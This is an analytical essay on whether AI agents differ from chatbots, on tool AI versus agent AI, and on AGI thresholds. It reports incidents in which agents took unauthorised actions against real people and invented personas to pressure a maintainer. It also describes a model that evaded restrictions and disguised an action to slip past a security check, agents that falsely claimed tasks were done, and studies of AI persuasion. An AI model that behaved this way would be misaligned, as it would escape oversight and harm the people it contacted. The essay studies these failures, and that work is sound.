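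Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools and harmful requests in six regulated fields. In some runs the model refused the request in its final message although it had already made the forbidden call, which cannot happen with a chatbot that has no tools. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79 per cent) it also made a forbidden call. For Claude the share was about 7 per cent. Explicit safety instructions made such cases rarer, but 219 remained across the six models.

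Gupta and colleagues describe this earlier study as a comparison of chat with tool use, but the models had tools in every run, so it can't show that tools make a model less safe. It does show that what an agent says is a poor record of what it does. For example, a manager who read only S8's final messages might count 266 refusals and think nothing was wrong.

### Tools that can only look

The actions in these studies would cause damage if carried out. One might expect tools that only retrieve information not to affect a model's refusals, since the person still receives only text.

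Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested eleven models that accept images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A typical request paired a photograph of someone picking a pocket with a question about how to do the same. The models could use tools to zoom in on the image, label its contents, read its text or run code on it. None of these actions changes anything in the outside world, so these systems are near S2 or S3.

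With tools, all eleven models more often failed to refuse harmful requests. The failure rate rose by 5.7 points on average, with increases from 14.6 to 16.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 38.7 to 51.3 per cent for GLM-5V-Turbo. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. The researchers suggest that the harmful request gets buried under observations about the picture. In support of this, repeating the request just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6 per cent. The models also failed about as often with a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture as with the real one (34.2 against 34.0 per cent), so making the call seems to have mattered more than what it returned.

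The number of tool calls is weaker evidence than the fake zoom because it was not randomized. A confusing picture might lead to more zooming and also make the harm harder to spot.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern for models that can retrieve outside information. Retrieval reduced refusals on all four sets of test questions. On some sets, the models refused almost as rarely as versions deliberately altered to stop refusing, and safety instructions only partly restored the refusals. The step from S0 to S1 looks like the most harmless in the series, and the harm a search can do gives no reason to expect it to change what the model is willing to say.

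Takehi and colleagues' results also contain the best evidence for the other side. The five models that failed least without tools also failed least with them. Without tools, failure rates ranged from 13.6 to 66.3 per cent across models, a gap several times larger than the effect of tools on any of them. So for an assistant that only looks at pictures, a test in chat is a decent guide to which model to choose. In Rodríguez and colleagues' study, where the tools could act, the ranking in chat did little to predict the ranking with tools.

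### Evidence that newer models hold up better

Lee and colleagues gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four of OpenAI's models, first alone and then inside five published systems for scientific research. They made each request three times and counted a failure if any answer gave harmful help.

On its own, GPT-5.2 failed on 2 per cent of the requests, or one out of 50. Inside three of the five systems it failed on 20, 24 and 72 per cent. Inside the other two it failed on 2 and 4 per cent, and chance could explain the difference from the bare model. These results should worry a developer who had tested only the bare model, especially since the requests did not try to trick it.

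GPT-6-Luna, the most recent of the four, did no worse on plain requests in any of the five systems. In the system where GPT-5.2's failure rate rose by 70 points, the rise was 46 points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and zero for GPT-6-Luna. This is roughly what one would expect if developers now train their models with agents in mind, and it is the best reason to think that the gap between chat and agent behaviour might be temporary.

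It would be premature to rely on this result, because the study covers one company's models and one kind of request. A model judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones would have worked. When the researchers tried to wear down the model's refusals, GPT-6-Luna did worse inside all five systems than alone. Even so, anyone who claims that tools always weaken refusals has to explain those zeros. Whether safety carries over depends on the model and on what the developer builds around it, so finding out requires testing the two together.

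### Six agents and twenty researchers

Chatbots were acceptable partly because they refused harmful requests and partly because a person read everything they wrote before acting on it. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) looked at what happens when that second safeguard is mostly missing. The organisers ran six agents for two weeks, two on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Each agent had its own virtual computer and email account, a memory that lasted between conversations, and a place in a group chat. It could run any command on its computer and rewrite its own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break things.

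The researchers describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used computing resources without limit. Some passed unsafe habits to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished. One agent, trying to keep a secret, disabled its own email program but left the secret information in place. The researchers also describe five attempts to make agents misbehave that mostly failed, including one in which an agent declined to help with forged email.

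Some of these failures also occur in chatbots. S0 can claim to have done something it hasn't, and people have complained about that since chatbots began. Other failures have no counterpart in S0. It can't disable an email program, and because a chatbot has one user at a time, it never has to work out whose orders count. An agent with an email address receives messages from anybody who writes to it, so it faces that question every day.

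The study gives no failure rates and has no chatbot for comparison. It was a search for examples, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Its agents also had much looser permissions than commercial products do. However, they hardly ever started work unasked, like S10, though in principle they could. People started most of what they did, and the scheduled jobs often failed to run. So most of the trouble came from systems that behaved more like S8, with a person around to notice, and didn't require an agent working alone for days.

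### 122 runs in July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs an agent also took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the open internet. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run.

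In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, but those nine runs were not independent, because some agents found and used things that earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the permitted route. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents were treating the people they contacted as part of the exercise. The five other models did not misbehave in this way in any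 of their 44 combined runs.

Like the Hugging Face attack, this is poor evidence about products on sale, but it makes the comparison with a chatbot easy. If Mythos 5 had been a text-only chatbot with the same filters off, it could have written a deceptive message to the volunteer, but a member of AISI's staff would have had to decide to send it.

AISI's explanation of its own lapse is the closest thing in these cases to the downward argument. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The old decision stayed in force while the models changed, although nobody there argued that Mythos 5 was no different from its predecessors. A person can reach the conclusion of a sorites in this way without accepting its premises. AISI now wants its staff to justify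 internet access each time.

### The same tools and a more persistent model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a difference that the phrase "a chatbot with tools" leaves out. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI staff had limited use of a new model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and go back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but the new model often kept trying.

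OpenAI once told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model instead followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which asked for results on a public website. A restriction blocked this, so the model spent an hour looking for a way around it and found one. Earlier models attempting the same job had given up on that part. Another time, a security check blocked something the model was doing, and the model disguised it so that the check would miss it. It told the user in its notes that it had done this to get past the check.

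The earlier models were agents too, and "a language model with tools" describes them just as well. The models changed in how long they kept going after a setback, which is clearly a matter of degree. The first premise of the downward argument also seems doubtful, because a company that trains one model to chat and another to work for days no longer has the same model in both products.

OpenAI says that many safety controls for AI assistants look at one action at a time and block it, allow it or ask the user. With the long-running model, each step could look acceptable while the sequence led somewhere nobody would have approved. Controls that check only single actions commit the continuum fallacy, because they treat a series of acceptable steps as acceptable overall. The company paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. It says the better question is "what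 outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. This is the company's own account of a short period of internal use, but it suggests that engineers can work on the difference between chatbots and agents.

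### Which conclusions survive

We can now apply the three earlier questions, about the conclusion, the property behind it and the need for a sharp line, to the office's new agent. The argument "We needn't test the agent, because we tested the chatbot" depends on how the model treats harmful requests in each setting. Many models treat them very differently in the two settings, while a few hardly differ, and the office can't know which kind it has bought without a test. The argument "We needn't limit what it may send" fails for the same reason as the earlier objection to a spending limit, since S0 can send nothing at all.

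Other conclusions are sound. An agent inherits its model's mistakes, so staff who check the chatbot's facts should check the agent's too. A model that is bad at arithmetic will still be bad at it when given access to the accounts, unless one of its new tools is a calculator. A chatbot's safety record is also some evidence of how the agent will behave. If a model readily helps with harmful requests in chat, there is no reason to expect better of it with tools.

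The claim that a business should be responsible under existing rules for what its agent does doesn't depend on agents being like chatbots. Hiring a van driver is different from buying a map, but the business is still responsible for the driver. Kolt's worry about the existing rules is practical. It may be hard to monitor or deter something that takes thousands of actions an hour, and finding the liable company after the money has gone is a poor substitute for stopping the payment. So a person who accepts existing liability rules can still want the limit on sending.

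The downward argument is strongest for agents whose effects are confined. An agent that tidies a copy of a spreadsheet, which a person will inspect before using, may run for days and need no more supervision than S0. Some of the evidence supports relying on restrictions around an agent rather than on the model itself. When Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal details from the results, the models tried to make forbidden calls about as often as before. But personal data appeared less often in the answers of all six models, by 6 to 31 points under neutral instructions. AISI's agents did not try to break out of the sealed environment that separated them from the institute's own systems. They did their damage, or tried to, through the internet connection that people had left open.

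So an office could reasonably treat a confined agent much as it treats its chatbot, but it would need to know that the confinement works and for how long. OpenAI's restrictions had been enough for its earlier models, which tried to get around them and then stopped trying, but the new model got past them in an hour.

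## The argument that tool AI is already agent AI

The most thorough way to confine an AI system is to have it show people a plan and let them carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. LessWrong, the forum where he posted it, credits him with the term "tool AI".

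### Google Maps does not drive

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which he called far more intelligent than he was at planning routes. It scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps doesn't steer the car, and Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to try to trick anybody.

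Karnofsky described the difference between tools and agents as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would most increase some quantity P, given data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A's likely results and other actions that would score well, while the agent carries out A. He wrote that programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows in nearly all modern software, so they can choose whether the program reports the result or acts on it. He expected this to be true of very capable AI too, though without much confidence.

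In the series, Karnofsky's tool stops at S5. It can work out that the supplier's meeting should move to Thursday and draft the email, but the user has to send it.

Karnofsky didn't expect AI systems to remain tools forever. Some people had objected that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that the tool could use the data it had, perhaps with a few safe ways of getting more, and recommend any further collection to a person. Once people had found that a particular review worked as intended, they could let the tool skip it. He could consistently distinguish tools from agents and describe a gradual way to move from one to the other.

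### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered about a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He mainly objected that showing someone a plan is harder than it sounds. A planner can't examine every possible plan for a hard problem, so it proposes a good one that its search happened to reach. The plan therefore depends on how the planner searches as well as on what the user asked for.

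The user then has to understand the plan. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full answer to "why?" is a tree of billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction. Making the system aim for plans that people understand could help, but it would then choose its words for their effect on the reader.

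Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. The forecast was accurate, and his death got rid of the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky suggested in the comments that a fixed procedure, with no goal of its own, should display the plan. Yudkowsky doubted that anything could explain a superhuman plan to people without considering which statements they would understand. Much of their disagreement is over whether the display must adapt to its readers. Adapting the wording can make the plan easier to understand, but it also makes readers easier to mislead. A fixed display can't manipulate readers this way, but it may print something that nobody can follow.

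Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and trading programs buy shares without a person's approval. But he never claimed that tools and agents were the same. He thought specialists would have to work out how much safer it is to have plans go through a person, and he admitted he had made little progress in describing what a person's approval gains.

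### Three objections that sound alike

People who say that tool AI is "really" agent AI may have any of three arguments in mind, which I will call the conceptual, equivalence and causal objections. I have reconstructed all three.

The conceptual objection is the continuum argument in its upward direction:

> No sharp line separates systems that show plans from systems that carry them out.
>
> Therefore tools are already agents.

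The equivalence objection is about the person who uses the tool:

According to this argument, if a person asks a system for a plan and carries it out, but cannot judge the plan well enough to improve or reject it, the result is the same as if the system had acted by itself.

The causal objection is a forecast:

> Agents get more done than tools, and being able to act also makes them more intelligent. Competing people and companies choose whatever gets more done, so agents will replace tools.

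Only the conceptual objection relies on the difference between tools and agents being gradual. The equivalence objection would be just as strong if the line between them were sharp, because it depends on how well people can judge plans. The causal objection assumes that tools and agents differ, since nobody would gain by replacing a tool with an agent if the tool were already an agent. It is therefore inconsistent to make both the conceptual and causal objections.

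The conceptual objection fails for the same reasons as the argument about beards. Its premise is also weaker here than in many other cases, because on any one journey either the driver or the software turned the wheel. I have not found this objection in the exchange between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern comes closest to this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where he writes that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary" between an algorithm and its environment. But he uses this to argue that a program can do more if it controls more of its environment, and his title implies that tools are not yet agents.

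### How much the person adds

Whether the equivalence objection works depends on the plan and the person. Gwern gives the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing opening moves. The rules stayed the same, but as the programs improved, the human partner had less to add.

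Chess tests only whether a person can improve on a plan, and rejecting a bad plan often takes less skill. A user who could never arrange her week as well as S5 does can still see that it has scheduled a meeting during her hospital appointment. She would be much less likely to spot a flaw in a DNA sequence. The equivalence objection is therefore strong only when the harm in a plan is hard for a careful reader to see.

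The argument is also strong when the harm comes from many people following the same advice. Gwern points out that drivers who obey Google Maps or Waze become "appendages" of the program, and that critics often accuse such programs of making local traffic worse. Drivers can refuse the route, but they cannot see the jam they are about to help cause.

Even so, a person who carries out a chatbot's plans by hand limits how much can go wrong in a day, because they can't send 10,000 emails in a morning.

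### Why tools might give way to agents

Gwern's causal argument has an economic half and an intelligence half. The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Suppose that a job takes a machine m minutes and a person then spends h minutes checking it. Removing the person makes the job faster by a factor of:

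> (m + h) / m = 1 + h/m

If the person and the machine each take one minute, removing the person doubles the speed. If a better machine needs only six seconds while the person still takes a minute, removing her makes the job 11 times faster, and if the machine needs six-tenths of a second, 101 times faster. Each increase in the machine's speed increases the gain from removing the person, which is a good reason to expect pressure on companies to move from S6 to S8.

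The intelligence half of Gwern's argument is that a system learns and reasons better if it can make its own choices, such as which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do whatever a tool does by answering questions and taking no other action. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act.

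That condition matters. The proof also covers only how well a system can perform, and an agent that can match any tool may still do harm that no tool could. Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list are internal, such as choosing which part of a picture to examine closely. S0 could make all of those choices and still have no way to email the supplier. His argument gives developers more reason to let a system direct its own thinking than to let it spend money.

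The causal objection has done well as a forecast. ChatGPT was close to S0 in 2022, and OpenAI now sells always-on agents. But those agents still ask before taking many sensitive actions, so competition has not removed human approval everywhere. Gwern expected something like this, since he acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the change.

Karnofsky had already considered a version of the objection, in which rival teams build agents to gain power. He replied that the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. People can expect teams to build agents and still want to prevent it, and they only have a reason to prevent it if agents are more dangerous than tools.

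### Tegmark's missing power

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has revived the term "tool AI". Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (November 2024) reported his claim that tool AI could bring "an amazingly inspiring future" if nobody built AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.

According to *The 95% AI*, Web Summit's summary of one of his talks, Tegmark distinguishes three powers: intelligence within a domain, generality and autonomy. He counts a controllable system with one or two of them as a tool, and thinks a system with all three could replace people entirely. His examples of tools include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars.

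Karnofsky's tool plans a route and leaves the driving to a person, whereas Tegmark also counts a self-driving car as a tool. He can therefore accept that the car is already an agent and still call it a tool, because it can do little except drive. The equivalence objection is harder for him to answer. A system with great intelligence and generality but no autonomy would have only two of the three powers, yet if people followed its advice without understanding it, they would give it much of the autonomy it lacked.

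Tegmark also requires tools to be controllable, which guards against this but leaves open how to show that a system is controllable. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes that developers use powerful neural networks to learn, extract what the networks have learned as verified code, and deploy that code instead of the networks. This would suit a route planner better than a system meant to discuss any topic, because it is hard to write down what counts as a correct answer to every question.

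He answers the causal objection by arguing that competitors will not want what they can't control. The Future of Life Institute quotes a post in which he called AGI so uncontrollable that "China won't want it either". That may prove right about a system that everybody expects to escape, but it is less convincing about the intermediate steps, where each new product is slightly more autonomous than the last and already has willing buyers.

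### A predictor with no stake in the answer

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a more technical proposal, "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence. The other would estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true, averaging over the theories.

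A language model learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would treat a sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans" only as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would separately estimate whether it is true.

The proposal also addresses self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a prediction of a patient's death that leads to the death. The researchers use the milder example of an election prediction that changes the result. They suggest asking the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence, so that its forecast can't come true merely because somebody read it.

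Bengio and colleagues accept that agency "is not binary but comes in degrees". They name three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do. A system can have more or less of each. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence, no goals and very few affordances. They think removing one pillar should be enough, but they restrict two in case one restriction fails.

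In a sequel, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for the part that answers questions. They call this part disinterested because the consequences of its answers don't affect its training. Most chatbots don't meet this condition, since developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards them for pleasing the reader. So although S0 only writes, it lacks the quality that made Karnofsky trust Google Maps.

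The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a rough illustration, if this meant erring in the same direction on 20 questions, each with an even chance, the odds against it happening by accident would be about a million to one. A bias that affected all 20 answers would make it far more likely, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing in training pushes towards such a bias.

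The guarantee is narrower than the phrase "non-agentic AI" might suggest. It doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data. The system needs a part that sorts claims from facts, and the researchers have specified what it must do but haven't built it. They also state that people can still use the predictor inside an agent.

*AI Safety* (2026) expects some people to build a predictor into a system that acts. Ordinary code, called scaffolding, would propose actions, and the predictor would estimate their harm. In the paper's example, the scaffolding proposes installing a software update, which goes ahead only if the predicted risks fall within limits that people have set. The whole system acts, so it is fair to call it an agent. But the predictor's job is to be a checker with no reason to lie about what the agent is doing, not to make the whole system a tool.

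The 2025 paper acknowledges that a less careful user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next, carry out each answer and report the result. The user and the system would then be running the same loop as an agent, and if the user approves everything without thinking, the equivalence objection is correct.

### Keeping a distance from the clear agents

None of these proposals requires a precise point at which tools become agents. An engineer can set a ten-tonne limit on a bridge without knowing the exact load that would bring it down, as long as she is sure that load is well above ten tonnes. Restricting two pillars of agency instead of one provides a similar safety margin.

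Tegmark's proposal can work in the same way. Generality and autonomy both come in degrees, so "all three powers" has borderline cases. Developers who wanted to avoid those cases could keep their most general and capable systems at S5, where people apply the changes. They would need to measure how much a system can do before a person intervenes, which may be difficult, but they wouldn't need to settle what S7 is.

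Karnofsky's plan to remove reviews one by one could use up the margin in small steps. It helps that he requires each change to work first, but testing changes one at a time may not reveal their combined effect. A developer who followed his plan would do better to compare each new version with S5 as well as with its predecessor.

### Persuasion for a pound

The upward argument is right on one important point, that text can change the world by changing what its readers do. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system in a sealed computer can still affect things through the people who operate it. There is now good experimental evidence of how strong this effect can be.

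*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to influence. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers assigned the persuaders at random and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

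The human persuaders included canvassers from a professional fundraising firm and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion on average, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models shifted it.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
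|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

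Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

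In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or the control model. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

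These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to read what a stranger wrote, and a pound they had just received is easier to give away than one from their savings.

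### What this means for a text-only chatbot

In the donation experiment, the AI wrote messages, as S0 does, and people gave more to charity, even though the AI had no access to their money. So a tool can be harmful even if it only provides information, and a developer who tests S0 should test what it can persuade people to do.

The results also strengthen the equivalence objection. One reason to trust S0 is that a person reads its answers before anything happens. If an answer contains dozens of claims and the reader can't tell which are false, her reading is a weaker check than it seems. The same may apply to a user at S6 who reads the agent's own reasons for a proposed action, although the experiments didn't test approvals.

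A defender of the upward argument could add that a chatbot told to raise money writes a message, reads the reply and adjusts its next message. If sending a message counts as an action, this chatbot meets the definition of an agent. Counting messages as actions is reasonable, and it makes a persuading chatbot a borderline case. But the argument doesn't extend to a chatbot asked to summarise tomorrow's meetings, because it isn't steering its reader toward a goal.

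It also doesn't make S0 the same as S10. The AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more on average, but they could all have kept the whole pound. In the political experiments, 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, so just over half did not. A system with access to people's accounts could take their money without persuading them.

S10 can do everything that S0 can, including persuade, so better persuasion makes both systems more powerful without removing the difference between them. S0 can persuade only the person who opened the chat, while S10 could choose whom to write to, wait a week and write again. A charity that worried about S0 putting too much pressure on donors might solve much of the problem by making it write short, slow messages. With S10, the charity would also have to decide whose addresses to give it.

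## AGI, and when gradualness does dissolve a distinction

People object to claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the grounds that change is gradual, and they are often right. For comparison, suppose a charity promises £100 to the first volunteer who grows a beard this winter. By March anyone can see who has a beard, but the prize depends on the day each volunteer's stubble became a beard, and there is no such day. A volunteer who objects that beards grow gradually has found a real fault in the rules.

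### When the objection is sound

The lack of a sharp line matters when a claim requires an all-or-nothing property but its subject has only a graded one. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI had this problem. According to natlikethat's newsletter essay *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board had the right to declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. If AGI arrives by degrees, the board could have defended a declaration in any of several years, and the choice of year might have been worth a great deal of money. On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032, which avoids any dispute about timing.

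The lack of a sharp line also matters when most real cases lie in the middle. Suppose a firm wants to assign its chatbots to one team and its agents to another, and it has two systems like S0, one like S9 and thirty between S4 and S7. S0 and S9 are as different as ever, but the managers will have to argue about thirty of the thirty-three systems. If thirty were near the ends and three in the middle, they would have to argue about only three. So this objection depends on which systems people use. It has some force for consumer products, now that the ordinary ChatGPT tab offers features from much of the series.

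A label can also combine properties that don't always occur together, as "agentic" does when people try to rank Claude against the Waymo car. This can happen with yes-or-no properties too, so gradualness isn't strictly the cause. But abilities that grow gradually seldom reach a given standard at the same time, so a system may meet some of the standards and fail others for years.

In *AI Doesn't Fit in a Box, and Neither Should Brains* (2026), Dasey raises the objection about the word "intelligent". He asks whether bean bags and tree stumps are chairs, and says of intelligence, "Wherever you draw the line, it's arbitrary." Chairs are a weak example, because nearly everything in a furniture shop is clearly a chair or clearly not one. Intelligence is a better example, because an AI system can be far ahead of most people at one task and behind a child at another.

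Dasey recommends asking whether a system can do the work, how well and at what cost. This is good advice, and he doesn't use the lack of a clear line to play down AI. He thinks people who insist AI isn't "really" intelligent are comforting themselves and will be unprepared for what it can do.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the milestone

Descriptions of generally intelligent machines have long combined very different abilities. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Language models can read Shakespeare and tell a joke, but greasing a car requires a robot.

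The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* on AI Snake Oil in May 2025. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard institute with which both have ties, they think AI's effects will depend on its long-term diffusion, or spread into ordinary use, and not on sudden breakthroughs.

They think a more competent version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web and run code, might already satisfy some definitions of AGI. It would beat people at chess, for example, by downloading a chess program. But they deny that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses or governments a reason to act. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal because the explosion was obvious and its effects were immediate.

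Their economic premise is that new technology takes decades to change an economy, because firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise, as they did with electricity and computers. Firms would still have to do this after an announcement of AGI. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted.

They also separate capability, how well a system solves the tasks it gets, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. Power depends on what people connect the system to and allow it to do, so they reject the idea of a critical level of capability beyond which people could no longer stay in control.

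Their last premise is about how to define AGI. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they need a definition that they can apply to a system when it comes out. OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes the state of the world. An AI system can't outperform medical researchers unless society lets it run experiments on patients, and no laboratory test can show whether society will. Definitions based on a system's internal workings, such as whether it truly understands, are hard to check. Definitions based on test scores avoid that problem, but developers can raise the scores without making the system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could only recognise AGI in retrospect.

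This argument doesn't commit the continuum fallacy. A milestone has to be a recognisable point, so the lack of such a point counts against calling AGI a milestone. The argument doesn't imply that systems before and after AGI are much the same.

The premise about power now looks the weakest. The OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a way around a restriction had more power than its designers meant to give it, because it was more capable and persistent than earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that designers can build better restrictions, as OpenAI then did. But if a more capable system can gain power that nobody granted it, the distinction between capability and power doesn't rule out a critical point.

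The economic premise has held up better, although some details are out of date. The essay says that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, but Meta's Muse now makes bookings. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The always-on agents of autumn 2026 are attempts at such an assistant. By using them, people should be able to tell within months whether they work well enough to count.

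### When AI speeds up AI research

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that, although capability grows gradually, something important happens when it passes a certain level. AI systems already do part of the work of developing new ones. If they contributed enough, progress might keep speeding up without further help.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power. A feedback loop alone does not qualify, since most technologies contribute to their own improvement in some way. The paper also distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from the full automation of AI research, which some people have treated as enough to produce it.

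*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the speed of progress as three quantities multiplied together:

> speed = baseline × ease of the next improvement × boost from AI's own help

As AI advances, the easy improvements run out, so further improvement gets harder, but the boost from AI's help grows. Leaving aside delays and holding the baseline fixed, progress speeds up if each advance raises the boost by a larger proportion than it lowers the ease of improvement, and slows down if it raises the boost by a smaller one. The ratio of these two effects therefore has a threshold at 1, like the threshold for epidemics.

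In a hypothetical example, two laboratories each take a month to make their first advance. At the first laboratory, the growing difficulty slightly outweighs the help from AI, so each advance takes 1 per cent longer than the one before. At the second, the help slightly outweighs the difficulty, so each takes 1 per cent less time. After a year the first has made 11 advances and the second 12, which looks like a difference of degree. The first laboratory needs about 14 years for its first hundred advances, and the next takes 2.7 months. The second needs a little over five years, and its next advance takes 11 days. The formula would let the second laboratory make any number of advances within 100 months, so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to limit it.

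Someone watching the two laboratories in the first year could easily miss this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that a system has crossed the threshold. A laboratory can grow quickly by buying more chips, and one that has crossed the threshold may look slow at first if its improvements take a long time to feed back into research. A better test would be whether progress still speeds up when staff and computing power stay the same.

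Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They expect bottlenecks such as the cost of computing and the slow collection of real-world data, but they admit they could be wrong and that self-improvement might bring "some discontinuities in impact". They want early-warning systems for self-improvement. They also say definitions of AGI don't capture it, because AGI could arrive long before self-improvement takes off, or long after.

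This seems right. The threshold for runaway acceleration depends on how quickly research is getting harder as well as on what AI can do, so two laboratories with the same model could be on different sides of it. AI that could do everything a researcher does would speed up research much more, so AGI is a rough sign that the threshold might be near. But anyone worried about runaway acceleration would do better to measure acceleration.

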